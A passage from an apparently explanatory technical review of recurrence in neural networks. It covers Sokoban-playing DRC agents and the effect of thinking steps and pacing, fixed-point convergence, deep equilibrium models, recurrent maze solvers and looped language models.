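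In the same comparison after 20 million steps, the DRC scored 80%, the ResNet 14% and the CNN 25%. The DRC's lead over the ResNet shrank from 66 points then to 3 points by a billion steps. Later figures from Taufeeque and colleagues, quoted by Anokhin and colleagues, are 99.3% for the DRC and 97.9% for the ResNet after two billion. Anokhin and colleagues stopped their own experiments at 50 million steps, when networks without carried state probably still had a lot to learn. Much of the advantage of carried state in Sokoban may therefore be that it makes a good policy easier to find.

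In an appendix, Guez and colleagues report a surprising result for the small agent they used to filter the medium levels. This agent, a DRC(1,1) with its state reset on every step, solved around 95% of the unfiltered levels, while the one-layer networks without carried state that Anokhin and colleagues trained never reached 5%. The designs differ in several ways. For example, the DRC has a fully connected layer that takes the whole board as input before the agent chooses a move, whereas Anokhin and colleagues first pool the board into a summary. Guez and colleagues don't say how long they trained this agent, but their other runs lasted a billion steps or more. Whatever explains the gap, a network with no memory and hardly any depth in its recurrent part can solve most unfiltered levels.

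It can't solve the medium levels, since they are the ones it failed ten times out of ten. Suppose agents A and B each solve 95% of ordinary levels, and B fails on half of the levels that A fails on. If A does the filtering, then A scores about 0% on the filtered set and B scores 50%, although they are equally good overall. (A might score slightly above 0 if tested again. A level that it solves one time in ten has a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts.)

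The filter for medium levels favors those that need more computation than one small network can do in a single step, so anything that supplies more computation will look more important there than on ordinary levels. This affects measurements of the value of recurrence on medium levels, including those Guez and colleagues made when they tested thinking steps. The medium set is useful for studying planning, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often an agent needs carried state.

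### Information missing from the picture

In many other tasks that researchers treat as fully observed, recurrent state can help by supplying missing information. Atari games are the standard example. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so researchers usually give the agent the last four frames.

In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) replaced one layer of DQN, the standard Atari agent of the time, with an LSTM and showed the agent one frame at a time instead of four. On nine games, this recurrent version, DRQN, did about as well on average as their four-frame DQN. It was significantly better on Frostbite (2,875 points against 519) and significantly worse on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). So the LSTM could recover motion from frames seen one at a time, but it showed no systematic advantage beyond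 that. Such an advantage might have been expected if Atari agents were badly short of computation per step, though a single LSTM layer trained on ten-step sequences was perhaps a weak test.

Later agents did benefit from recurrence. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) cites R2D2, a 2018 agent that learns from stored sequences of play, as an earlier case where recurrence improved Atari scores. The paper's own method, RISE, gives a strong existing agent an LSTM that reads the last 160 observations. This raised the agent's typical score across the Atari games, measured relative to human players, by 35.6%.

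RISE also added a network, already trained to classify photographs, to prepare the LSTM's input. When Clark and colleagues replaced that network with simple shrunken images, the gain was smaller but didn't vanish, so recurrence seems to account for part of the gain. Performance kept improving as they lengthened the window from 20 observations to somewhere between 80 and 160. Measuring velocity can't explain that improvement, because it takes only a few frames. But a longer window supplies both more history and more sequential LSTM updates, and the experiment doesn't show which helped. An older agent, Rainbow, gained nothing from recurrence in either form.

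The observation also doesn't show how much time remains before the episode's time limit, a problem Pardo and colleagues warned about. In Boxoban, this should hardly affect early moves, because at a discount factor of 0.97, a reward 120 steps away is worth less than 3% of an immediate one. It matters more for the agent's estimate of future reward, which ought to fall as time runs out. The DRC computes this estimate from the same recurrent state as its moves, so it could learn to count steps there even if counting didn't improve its moves.

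### Unfamiliar levels and repeated mistakes

Memory can also help when an agent observes the full state but is unsure how to act. An agent trained on a limited set of levels may meet a new one where several rules fit what it saw in training. It fully observes the new level but doesn't know which rule is correct, and the results of its own actions are evidence about that. *Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) calls this situation an epistemic POMDP.

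One of their examples is a guessing game in which the agent must name what an image shows, and sees the same image again after a wrong answer. An agent that could classify every image perfectly would need no memory. But suppose the agent assigns an unfamiliar image a probability of 0.6 of being a shirt and 0.4 of being a coat. If it has no memory and always gives its best guess, it says "shirt" every time, and there is a 40% chance that it never gets the answer right. An agent that remembers its first guess can switch to "coat" on the second attempt.

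This could explain some of the benefit of recurrence in games with varied levels and unfamiliar objects. It could also apply to OpenAI's project to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, which Ghugare and colleagues mention as an example of using memory on "fully observed" tasks. OpenAI varied the simulated physics between training episodes, so the hand's past movements contained information about friction and weight that the current observation lacked.

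This explanation applies less to Sokoban, where the rules never change and 900,000 training levels leave little doubt about them. A milder version of the guessing problem remains, though. If a memoryless agent always takes its highest-rated move and walks in a circle back to a board it has already seen, it will repeat the same moves until time runs out. An agent with recurrent state can break out of the loop, because its state will usually be different the second time.

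Remembering that it has been in a position before is useless to a perfect player but useful to an imperfect one, because it is evidence that the last attempt failed. Anokhin and colleagues measured solve rates with agents that always took their highest-rated move, so the memoryless networks may have failed some levels because they got stuck in loops. Loops are unlikely to account for most of the difference, since agents that carried state also had much higher returns during training, when agents sample their moves at random from the policy.

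### Depending on state without needing it

If agents carry state mainly because they are short of computation, recurrence should help little when the task is fully observed, each decision is fairly easy and the network is already deep. *μVLA* (2026) reports a test close to this. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a robot controller that uses a seven-billion-parameter language model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The recurrent version adds 64 vectors that pass from one environment step to the next.

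On five tasks that require memory, the best version of this change doubled average success from 42% to 84%. On LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks where everything relevant is visible, a recurrent version reached 96.2%, compared with a published 97.1% for the original. It was about a point better on two of the four task groups and one to five points worse on the other two. Recurrence therefore showed no overall benefit on LIBERO, but this is limited evidence because a model that already succeeds 97% of the time has little room to improve. Another recurrent variant, which updated its memory with a running average so that training could not adjust it across steps, fell to 44.8%.

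A further test of the 96.2% model showed that it had come to depend on regular updates to its recurrent state, even though that state gave it no clear advantage. OpenVLA-OFT normally predicts eight movements at once and carries them all out before taking a new observation. The recurrent model took a new observation after every movement, as it had in training. When the experimenters made it carry out eight movements at a time, its state received only an eighth of the usual updates, and success on the longest tasks fell from 95.8% to 5.4%. The original controller, which also carries out eight movements at a time, scored 94.5% on those tasks.

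The Sokoban results may show a similar effect. The trained DRC fails many more levels when its carried plan is removed, yet a smaller network trained without carried state solves most ordinary levels. The comparison is indirect because the networks and tests differ. But a network that always has a plan during training gets little practice choosing moves without one, so removing the plan afterward overstates how much the task required it. To find out what the task requires, researchers have to train a network without carried state from the start, and train it long enough to distinguish slow learning from an inability to solve the task.

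## What happens when a network is applied repeatedly to the same input?

A network can run its layers again on the same input if one pass isn't enough. The DRC makes three passes per environment step, and some of the maze solvers below make thousands. No new information arrives between passes, so the final recurrent state can depend only on the input, the starting state, and the number of passes. It can therefore hold history only to the extent that it still depends on the starting state.

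### Repeated updates as a deep network

Unrolling k updates on a fixed input x gives s₁ = f(s₀, x), s₂ = f(s₁, x) and so on, up to sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, x). As in the DRC, the updates form a network of k layers that share their weights, which is called weight-tied depth. Each layer receives x and the previous layer's output.

According to *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019), a weight-tied network can reproduce any deep network at the same depth, even one whose layers all do different things, with a width that grows only in proportion to that depth. To reproduce a three-layer network, for example, we can divide the state into three slots. Each update applies the first layer to the input, the second layer to the old contents of slot 1, and the third layer to the old contents of slot 2, then writes the results in slots 1, 2 and 3 respectively. After three updates, slot 3 holds the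 original network's output.

Weight tying also lets a network run for more steps than it used in training. A recurrent network trained with 30 updates can apply the same update a 31st or a 3,000th time, whereas a network with 30 different layers has no further layer to apply. Whether the extra updates improve the answer depends on what they do to the state.

### Why the input goes in again

Suppose a network receives its input x only once, as its starting state h, and then repeats the update h ← 0.5h. After ten updates, the states for inputs of 1 and 3 are about 0.001 and 0.003, and both keep shrinking towards 0. If the network instead adds the input at every update, so that h ← 0.5h + x, the state approaches 2 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 3, so the two inputs remain distinguishable however long the network runs.

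*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument for re-injecting the input. If the input appears only in the starting state, a network that reaches the same final state from every starting state also reaches the same final state for every input. Without re-injection, the network can respond differently to different inputs only if its final state depends on where it started. But then errors that enter the state can also persist, and the network has no clean copy of the input to check them against. The DRC re-injects its input on every tick.

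### Convergence to a fixed point

With an input of 1, the update is h ← 0.5h + 1. The table shows what happens from two different starting states.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.998 |
| Starting from 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.008 |

Both runs approach 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Each update halves the distance to it. This is a simple example of iterative refinement, in which every update applies the same correction rule to the current guess and the corrections shrink as the guess improves.

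An update is a contraction if it brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor c below 1:

|f(a, x) − f(b, x)| ≤ c |a − b|

Here c is 0.5. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point for each input, and repeated updates approach it from any starting state. A network that is not a contraction can still converge.

In the table, the starting states differ by 10, but after ten updates the results differ by only about 0.01, so the final state gives little indication of where the run started. When a network has a single attracting fixed point for the current input, a fully converged state depends only on that input and stores no history. This makes convergence useful as a test.

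But real agents rarely run the network until it converges on every environment step. With c = 0.5, each tick halves any difference between two starting states, so an eighth remains after three ticks. If each tick shrinks the difference by only 1%, 97% remains after three, and the state can retain information about recent events for quite a while, even though that information would eventually fade.

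A carried state can also save time without affecting the final answer. Suppose the input x to h ← 0.5h + x changes from 1 to 1.1, which moves the fixed point from 2 to 2.2. The network needs five updates to come within 0.01 of the new fixed point if it starts from the old answer of 2, and eight if it starts from 0. The old answer helps here only because the input changed so little.

Networks can also have several fixed points for the same input. Take the update

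h ← tanh(2h + x)

and let x be 3 while a red light is on, −3 while a green light is on, and 0 when both are off. After one flash of red, the state settles near 0.96 and stays there. After a flash of green it settles near −0.96. The input is now 0 in both cases, so the state is storing one bit about the past. In general, if a state has settled at one of n attracting fixed points, it can hold at most log₂ n bits of history.

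While either light is on, this network has only one fixed point, so a new flash overwrites the record of the old one. Whether a network retains information about its starting state may therefore depend on its current input.

### Value iteration

Value iteration, the standard method for computing V\* in a known Markov decision process, is a larger example of a contraction. It starts from any guess V and repeats

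V(w) ← max over a of [ R(w, a) + γ Σ T(w, a, w′) V(w′) ]

where the sum runs over the next states w′. Each update multiplies the largest possible error by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, the bound falls to 1.08% of its starting value after 43 updates and to 0.97% after 44, so it takes 44 updates to get it below 1%. At 0.97, the discount that Guez and colleagues used for the DRC, it takes 152.

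The reward R corresponds to the re-injected input. Without it, each update would only discount the previous values, and they would all shrink to 0 whatever the task.

The bound covers the worst case, and many problems need fewer updates. On the twelve-cell path, with an exit worth 1 at the end, a discount of 0.9, and an agent that may wait at the entrance, the true value of the entrance is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. If the initial guess is 0 for every cell, the correct value reaches the entrance after 12 updates, since information travels one cell per update. If the initial guess is 10, the estimate for the entrance remains too high until update 33, because each update lowers the estimated value of waiting there by only 10%. Both runs end with the same values, but the worse starting state requires 21 more updates.

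### From learned halting to maze solvers

Like value iteration, a network applied repeatedly to the same input needs a rule for when to stop. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) had the network learn when to stop. After each update, an extra unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The final state is an average of the states after each update, weighted by these numbers, with the last number reduced so that the weights add up to 1. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three updates and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The training loss includes a penalty for each update, because otherwise the network would tend to continue for as long as possible.

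One of Graves's tasks shows recurrence without history unusually clearly. The network received a single list of 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to report whether the number of 1s was odd. With one update, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a low enough penalty per update, the average error fell below 5%. There was no earlier input to remember, so the improvement had to come from extra computation. However, the results were quite sensitive to the penalty, which the experimenter had to choose by hand. The method also brought no large gain in predicting text.

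Bai and colleagues observed that the states of weight-tied networks for text tended towards a fixed point as depth increased, so they built the deep equilibrium model, which solves for the fixed point directly. It uses a general equation solver to find an s for which f(s, x) − s = 0. For h ← 0.5h + 1, this means solving 0.5h + 1 = h, which gives 2 without first computing 1, 1.5 and 1.75.

A fixed point also reduces the memory needed for training. Training a deep network normally requires storing the output of every layer to work out how a change in the weights would affect the result. At a fixed point, the final state is enough, because the result doesn't depend on the steps taken to reach it. In the example with a general input x, the fixed point h satisfies h = 0.5h + x, so a change in x changes h by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as much. Adding up the effects through all the updates, 1 + 0.5 +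 0.25 + …, gives the same answer.

This reduced memory use by up to 88% in language-modelling experiments by Bai and colleagues, with accuracy similar to or slightly better than that of comparable layered models. However, the gradients are approximate in practice, which often makes training unstable, according to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025). That paper introduces a version that uses reversible updates to compute the gradients exactly.

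Other researchers asked whether extra updates could let a network solve problems harder than any in training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on easy puzzles and ran them for longer on harder ones. The networks did better than feedforward ones, but only on somewhat harder puzzles. For example, after training on 9×9 mazes, they could solve 13×13 ones. With many more updates their answers deteriorated, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call "overthinking".

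Bansal and colleagues made two changes. They fed the puzzle in again at every update, which they call recall, and they trained the network to improve partial solutions. For this training, they ran the network for a random number of updates, treated the result as a new starting state, and trained it only on the updates that followed. This made the network less likely to learn behaviour tied to a particular update number, such as an operation it performs only on the fifth update.

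After training on 9×9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Networks with only recall solved 83%, and no network without recall could extrapolate to this size. With 2,000 updates, or about 10,000 layers, a network with both changes solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and it got one pixel wrong in 20 of the 100 test mazes.

They also tested what happened when they replaced the network's state. The network normally solved 13×13 mazes within 50 updates. When they set the state to zeros after update 50, the network solved the maze again. In another test, they replaced the state with one from a different maze while continuing to feed in the original, and the network still solved the original maze. Its final answer therefore depended on the current input and not on the state it resumed from.

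### Path independence

Anil and colleagues call a network path independent on an input if it ends up with the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. They contrast x ← x + 1, whose result depends on both the starting value and the number of updates, with x ← (x + 1)/2, which approaches 1 from any starting value.

To measure how much a network's final state depends on its starting state, experimenters run it on one input until it settles, then run it on the same input again, starting from the state it reached on a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, one network scored 0.32 and solved 87% of mazes from its usual starting state, but none when the experimenters searched for a bad starting state. Another scored 1.00 and solved every maze in both conditions.

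Across many networks, higher scores correlated with better performance on harder problems. Anil and colleagues retrained twelve of them to test whether the link was causal. Starting half of the training examples from random states raised both the score and accuracy, while penalising similar results from different starting states lowered both. These interventions could have affected the networks in other ways, but the results support the idea that a network uses extra updates better when its result depends less on the starting state.

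In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested one network from Bansal and colleagues and one from Anil and colleagues on mazes unlike those used in training. The training mazes had no loops and always started in a dead end. Given enough updates, the Bansal network solved every such maze they tried, up to 99×99. When the start could have several open neighbours, it solved only 72% of mazes, even at the original 9×9 size. When the mazes contained loops, accuracy fell sharply, and running more than 30 updates didn't help.

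The mistakes suggest that the network had learned something close to dead-end filling, a simple procedure that fills in every open square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and finish, and repeats until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the solution. A loop has no dead end, so it stays open too. The network's output matched this procedure in 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes, including cases where the procedure gives the wrong answer. More updates can't correct those answers, because the procedure has already reached its fixed point. However, dead-end filling would have solved many of the mazes with an open start where the network failed.

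Knutson and colleagues also found that the Bansal network usually doesn't converge. After 3,000 updates, it alternated between two states in 79% of the smallest mazes and at least 88% of those at each larger size they analysed. It still gave the right answers, because the layer that produces the output can map both states to the same picture. Convergence did not predict which network was more accurate, since the Anil network always settled at a fixed point but its accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59×59.

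This also complicates the claim that a settled state holds no history. Two runs may end up alternating between the same two states but out of step, and the starting state can affect which of the two a run is in at a given step. Path independence as Anil and colleagues define it allows this, so a path-independent network could still keep a bit of history in its timing.

### Looped language models

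Most language models are transformers. They predict the next word or part of a word by passing text through a stack of blocks. Each block combines information from different positions in the text and then processes each position separately. A looped language model runs some of these blocks several times before making each prediction, and each loop is a tick. Two of the larger examples are Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops, and Ouro, with up to 2.6 billion parameters and four loops.

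Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 loops on school mathematics problems (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

In the models that settled, each block had its own fixed point, so the state after each block stopped changing from one loop to the next. Suppose the update h ← 0.5h + 1 is split into two blocks, one that halves the state and one that adds 1. Once the state has converged, the first block takes it from 2 to 1 and the second returns it to 2 in every loop. Blayney and colleagues found that the blocks' attention patterns, which determine where in the text they take information from, became nearly constant too.

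Re-injection again seems important. In randomly initialised models, every design was unstable without it, and most were stable with it. Ouro doesn't re-inject its input, but its arrangement of normalisation layers, which rescale the state, stayed unstable when the experimenters added re-injection.

Part of the explanation is that a looped model without re-injection normally adds each block's output to the state, so the linear part of the update carries the whole state forward. Models with re-injection usually have a layer that mixes the state with the input and shrinks the state. In three models that other researchers had converted from ordinary transformers, this layer multiplied the state by a matrix whose largest eigenvalue had a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52, similar to the 0.5 in the numerical example. These values describe only the linear part of the update, so they don't prove that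 the whole update is a contraction.

### Do the loops contain a hidden chain of thought?

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A looped model might carry out similar steps in its recurrent state without writing them down. Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can simulate one step of a chain of thought per loop, but the proof doesn't show that training produces such a model.

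In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) looked for these steps in a task where every intermediate answer is known. The model reads a shuffled list of arrows that link 16 nodes in a ring, then has to name the node it would reach after a given number of hops from a starting node. They trained small looped models and ordinary ones of the same total depth on only the text of the prompts and answers, so the models were never told which nodes lay along the way.

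A model with four layers applied eight times in a loop learned the task in all five training runs. A model with 32 different layers, and about eight times as many parameters, failed in all five, but succeeded in four out of five at a lower learning rate. So the 32-layer model can represent a solution, and looping mainly made one easier to find over a wider range of training settings.

Probes showed that the looped models advanced along the ring as they ran. On eight-hop questions, a model with 16 loops made about one hop per loop in two of the three runs that Sesodia and colleagues examined, then did nothing further in the remaining loops. A model with four loops made several hops per loop. The ordinary 32-layer model that had learned the task showed no such progression. On four-hop questions, probes found none of the nodes beyond the start in its first 25 layers, then all of them within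 the next five.

Sesodia and colleagues then replaced part of the state, at the position where the answer begins, with the corresponding part from a question with a different starting node. In two of three runs, doing this after the second loop or later made the model always finish the other question's walk. By contrast, when Bansal and colleagues swapped the state of a maze solver, it went back to solving the maze it had been given. The maze solver seems to keep correcting its state against the input, while the looped transformer, which has no re-injection, seems to continue from the position encoded in its state. An error in that state would therefore be more likely to persist.

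The copied state may not simply encode a position on the ring. When the other question also had a different ring, the model in only one of five runs reached the node expected from combining the two walks.

Evidence from large models is weaker. Sesodia and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found little sign of a chain of intermediate steps in Huginn. Lu's team read Huginn's states using the model's own output layers and trained no probes, so they may have missed steps that those layers don't decode. Huginn was also trained on ordinary text with a random number of loops, which makes it less likely to learn a particular step for each loop.

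How quickly Huginn settles also limits what its loops could be doing. Blayney and colleagues trained probes to answer multiple-choice science questions from its states, and accuracy rose for about ten loops before levelling off. Once the state stops changing, more loops can't add further steps, so a long chain of steps, one per loop, seems unlikely in Huginn. A few steps in the early loops would still fit the evidence.

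### When more loops help, stall or harm

Extra loops help most when a harder problem needs more repetitions of the same procedure. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built a small looped transformer that stops once a further update would change its state very little. In one test, the model had to track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. After training on sequences of 32, it got 98.1% right on sequences of 128, and it used more loops on longer sequences. It also solved 94.2% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 74.7% for TRM, an earlier looped model of the same size with a more complicated two-level loop.

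A model that stops on convergence will run for its maximum number of steps if its state oscillates, as the Bansal maze solver's does. Movahedi and colleagues address this by moving the state only part of the way to its new value at each step. For example, starting from 0, the update h ← 2 − h alternates between 0 and 2 forever, although 1 is a fixed point. If each update moves only halfway, the state goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. This "damping" keeps the same fixed points and can make the state converge to some that did not attract it before, though it doesn't always work.

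Once a model is close to its fixed point, further loops change little. Most of the Sudoku improvement came before half of the puzzles had met the stopping condition. If the answer is wrong near the fixed point, as with the looped mazes, running the model for longer won't fix it.

The same stability can keep a model's predictions from getting worse when it runs for more loops than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a small Parcae model that differed only in how much of the state the linear part of the update kept from one loop to the next. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16. The version that kept a quarter of the state predicted text about equally well when run for many more loops. The version that kept all of it got worse beyond the number of loops used in training, and its state continued to grow.

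Ouro shows a milder decline. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger Ouro model on logic circuits where guessing gives 50%. The model scored 53.0% with one loop, 64.2% with the four loops used in training, and 58.3% with 32.

Ouro rescales its state at the end of every loop. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed this rescaling from the finished model, accuracy fell to zero because the model no longer answered with either of the two allowed words. Uncontrolled growth of the state does not explain this, since its size never rose above about twice its one-loop value. Small models trained from scratch without the rescaling did at least as well as those with it, and better when run for more loops than in training. They conclude that a model has to run the same loop it was trained with.

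Matching loops can't be the whole explanation, because the small models trained with rescaling also got worse when run for a different number of loops than usual, even though they were unaltered. Both sets of results would make sense if extra loops do harm when they produce states that the later layers never received in training. Altering the loop can produce such states immediately, and an unstable loop produces them gradually. A stable loop mostly avoids the problem because its later states are almost the same as its earlier ones.

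Extra loops can help, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that training with N loops takes about N times as much computation, and that using this computation for N times as many parameters usually works better. By that standard, Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, should be compared with an ordinary model with about 10 billion parameters. Their own model, Loopie, uses only two loops and outperforms an ordinary model that took the same time to train, but it performs about 42% more computation per word in its main blocks. It makes up the time by needing less memory, which allows larger batches, so some of its advantage comes from using the hardware more efficiently rather than from looping itself.

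## What do agents gain from extra thinking time?

The DRC runs three ticks on every environment step, however hard the position is. Experimenters can give it more by making it wait. On a thinking step, the agent receives the same picture again and its recurrent state advances by three ticks as usual, but the game ignores the move it chooses. Six thinking steps add 54 layers of processing before the step on which the agent makes its first real move. The repeated pictures show nothing new about the puzzle, so if the agent then plays better, the likeliest reason is that it has done more work on the first picture. (Seeing the same picture several times could also have side effects of its own.)

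### Forced thinking steps in Sokoban

Guez and colleagues judge planning by what an agent can do rather than by its internal mechanism. One of their criteria is that an agent that plans should do better when it has more time before it acts. They introduced a test of this in which they took five DRC networks trained on unfiltered levels and forced each to take up to ten "no-op" actions at the start of every episode, using the same 5,000 medium levels for all of them. With the extra time, the networks solved about 5% more levels. An LSTM with a flat recurrent state did not improve.

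The LSTM also carries its state from step to step, so recurrence alone does not explain why the DRC gains from a few warm-up steps. But flat LSTMs were much weaker at Sokoban overall, so they may not have had a decent plan to refine.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a newly trained DRC(3,3) on 50,000 medium levels. Its success rate rose from 76.6% with no thinking steps to 81.3% with six. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, report that the gain levelled off or shrank slightly beyond six steps. Bush and colleagues trained another DRC agent and found that up to five thinking steps helped it on both medium and hard levels, so the effect isn't limited to a single training run.

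These experiments use the harder levels because the DRC already solves nearly all of the unfiltered ones, so thinking time could help very little there. Extra computation is also more likely to help on the medium levels because of how Guez and colleagues filtered them.

The net gain of 4.6 to 4.7 points combines a larger gain on some levels with losses on others. The table compares the agent's results on each medium level with six thinking steps and with none.

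| Outcome | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without thinking steps | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher return with thinking steps | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower return with thinking steps | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both ways | 16.50% |

With extra thinking steps, the agent solved about 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, but failed about 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. A search program that kept the best plan it had found so far would not lose levels this way. The DRC seems to occasionally replace a good plan with a worse one, which may be why the gain stops growing.

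Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared eight thinking steps with none throughout training and found a strong benefit within the first 70 million of two billion environment steps. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Without thinking steps, the agent's success rate on medium levels rose from 47.9% after 100 million environment steps to 76.6% at the end of training, which left fewer failures for extra thinking time to fix. The agent may also have learned to get the time it needed by itself.

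### Longer solutions and less hasty play

If extra ticks let the network extend a plan further, levels with longer solutions should need more ticks. To check this, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found optimal solutions with A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves remaining. They estimated the remaining moves by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A\* took from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level.

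Levels that the agent first solved with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. The number of positions that A\* had to examine was at best weakly related to the number of thinking steps needed. The two measures can disagree because A\*'s search also depends on how well its distance estimate guides it, so it may find a long solution easily or have difficulty finding a short one. The DRC presumably relies on different rules of thumb, so it struggles with different levels.

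A smaller network, DRC(1,1), also solved more levels when given thinking steps, but the newly solved levels did not get longer as the number of steps increased. With one layer and one tick per environment step, it may be unable to build long plans even when it has time.

Without thinking time, the agent may fail because it moves the boxes in the wrong order. In one level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, it began by pushing the nearest convenient box one square to the right. By the time it went back for a second box, it could no longer get a third one to its target. Given six thinking steps, it pushed the second box first and solved the level.

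This seems fairly typical. On levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without those steps, and the fourth earlier. Across all levels, though, it placed each box sooner on average when given thinking steps. So the extra time mainly delays the early boxes on levels where placing them quickly would have been a mistake.

The result for the fourth box is less informative. The agent failed these levels without thinking time, and the analysis leaves out boxes that never reached a target, so few failed attempts can have a fourth placement to compare.

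Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that haste could be a reasonable habit for an agent with limited computation, since every step costs 0.1 in reward. We can estimate how much waiting has to achieve to be worth it. With a discount factor of 0.97, six steps of delay multiply what the agent gains by solving a level, compared with failing it, by 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. This already includes the step penalty, because an agent that fails pays the penalty for nearly the whole episode whether it waits or not. Waiting six steps therefore pays only if it makes success about 1.2 times as likely, for example by raising it from 50% to 60%. (This ignores the smaller rewards for individual boxes and any saving from a shorter solution.)

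On medium levels, the success rate rose by a factor of only 1.06. An agent that waited six steps on every medium level would probably lose reward overall, even though it solved more levels. If the agent already had more than an 83% chance of solving a level, waiting six steps could never increase its expected reward. Training should therefore favor an agent that waits only on levels where waiting helps a lot.

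### Walking in circles

The DRC's only actions are the four moves, but it can delay by walking around without touching a box. In a second level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, the agent went back and forth several times before its first push and then solved the level. When given six thinking steps, it walked straight to the first box and played the same solution. They call the back-and-forth "pacing" and propose that the agent does it to get more computation.

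To study this on many levels, the researchers looked for cycles, which are sequences of moves that return the game to an earlier position. A cycle makes no progress on the board and incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step, so it needs some other explanation.

They found that most cycles start within the first five steps of an episode. If cycles were mistakes that were equally likely at any time, they would be spread over the whole episode. The start is also when the carried state has had the least time to build up a plan, as with the shallow networks of Anokhin and colleagues. But timing alone is weak evidence, because the agent may wander more before it has reached any boxes.

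In the next test, the agent got six thinking steps before its first move, and about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. The levels were the same, so their layout alone can't be what makes the agent walk in circles.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues then replaced cycles wherever they occurred in an episode, giving the agent N thinking steps when it was about to begin a cycle of N steps. They found 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after discarding ones that repeated the positions of another cycle. In 86.74% of cases, the agent did not start a cycle immediately after the thinking steps, and in 82.39% it did not start one during the next N steps either. So the effect isn't limited to the first few moves, and thinking steps seem to remove most of the agent's need to walk in cycles.

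They also had the agent stand still for as long as the cycle lasted, then compared its path afterward with its original path after the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, the two paths were identical for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the unfiltered training set. The agent therefore probably didn't benefit from something it did or saw during the cycle, such as looking at the board with the player in a different place.

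However, we would also expect identical paths if the cycle had been useless. If an agent takes a wrong turn, comes back and resumes a plan it already had, replacing the detour with thinking steps would probably leave that plan unchanged. The comparison shows that thinking steps can replace a cycle, but it doesn't show that either improves the plan. The evidence for improvement is the higher success rates and the changes in the agent's internal plan while it paces.

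Some cycles are probably accidents. About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, compared with closer to 40% for the smaller network, DRC(1,1). Garriga-Alonso and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller network cycling by accident more often.

They also built a level with one box next to a target and two equally good routes for the player. The agent walked three steps along the right-hand route, returned to the start and took the left-hand one. It seems to have switched between two plans that were both good enough, which looks like pacing but gains nothing. In a level from the medium training set, the agent fails because it keeps pushing one of two boxes onto a target, taking it off again and replacing it with the other.

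If most early pacing serves to get more computation, this helps explain why thinking steps became less useful on medium levels late in training. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent came to find more levels easy and learned when to pace. Adding six thinking steps therefore partly gives the agent time it would have taken anyway. The measured gain of 4.7 points would then understate how much the agent depends on time to compute, because the agent also paces when no steps are added.

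### Where more time stops helping

A search program can usually solve harder puzzles if it runs longer. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested how far this holds for the DRC on 23 collections of levels made by other people, many of them on larger boards. The DRC's final layers accept only boards of the original size, so for larger boards the researchers used probes that read the agent's next move from the squares of the recurrent state. They gave the agent 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 thinking steps.

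| Collection | Levels | Solved with no thinking steps | Best result | Thinking steps at best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
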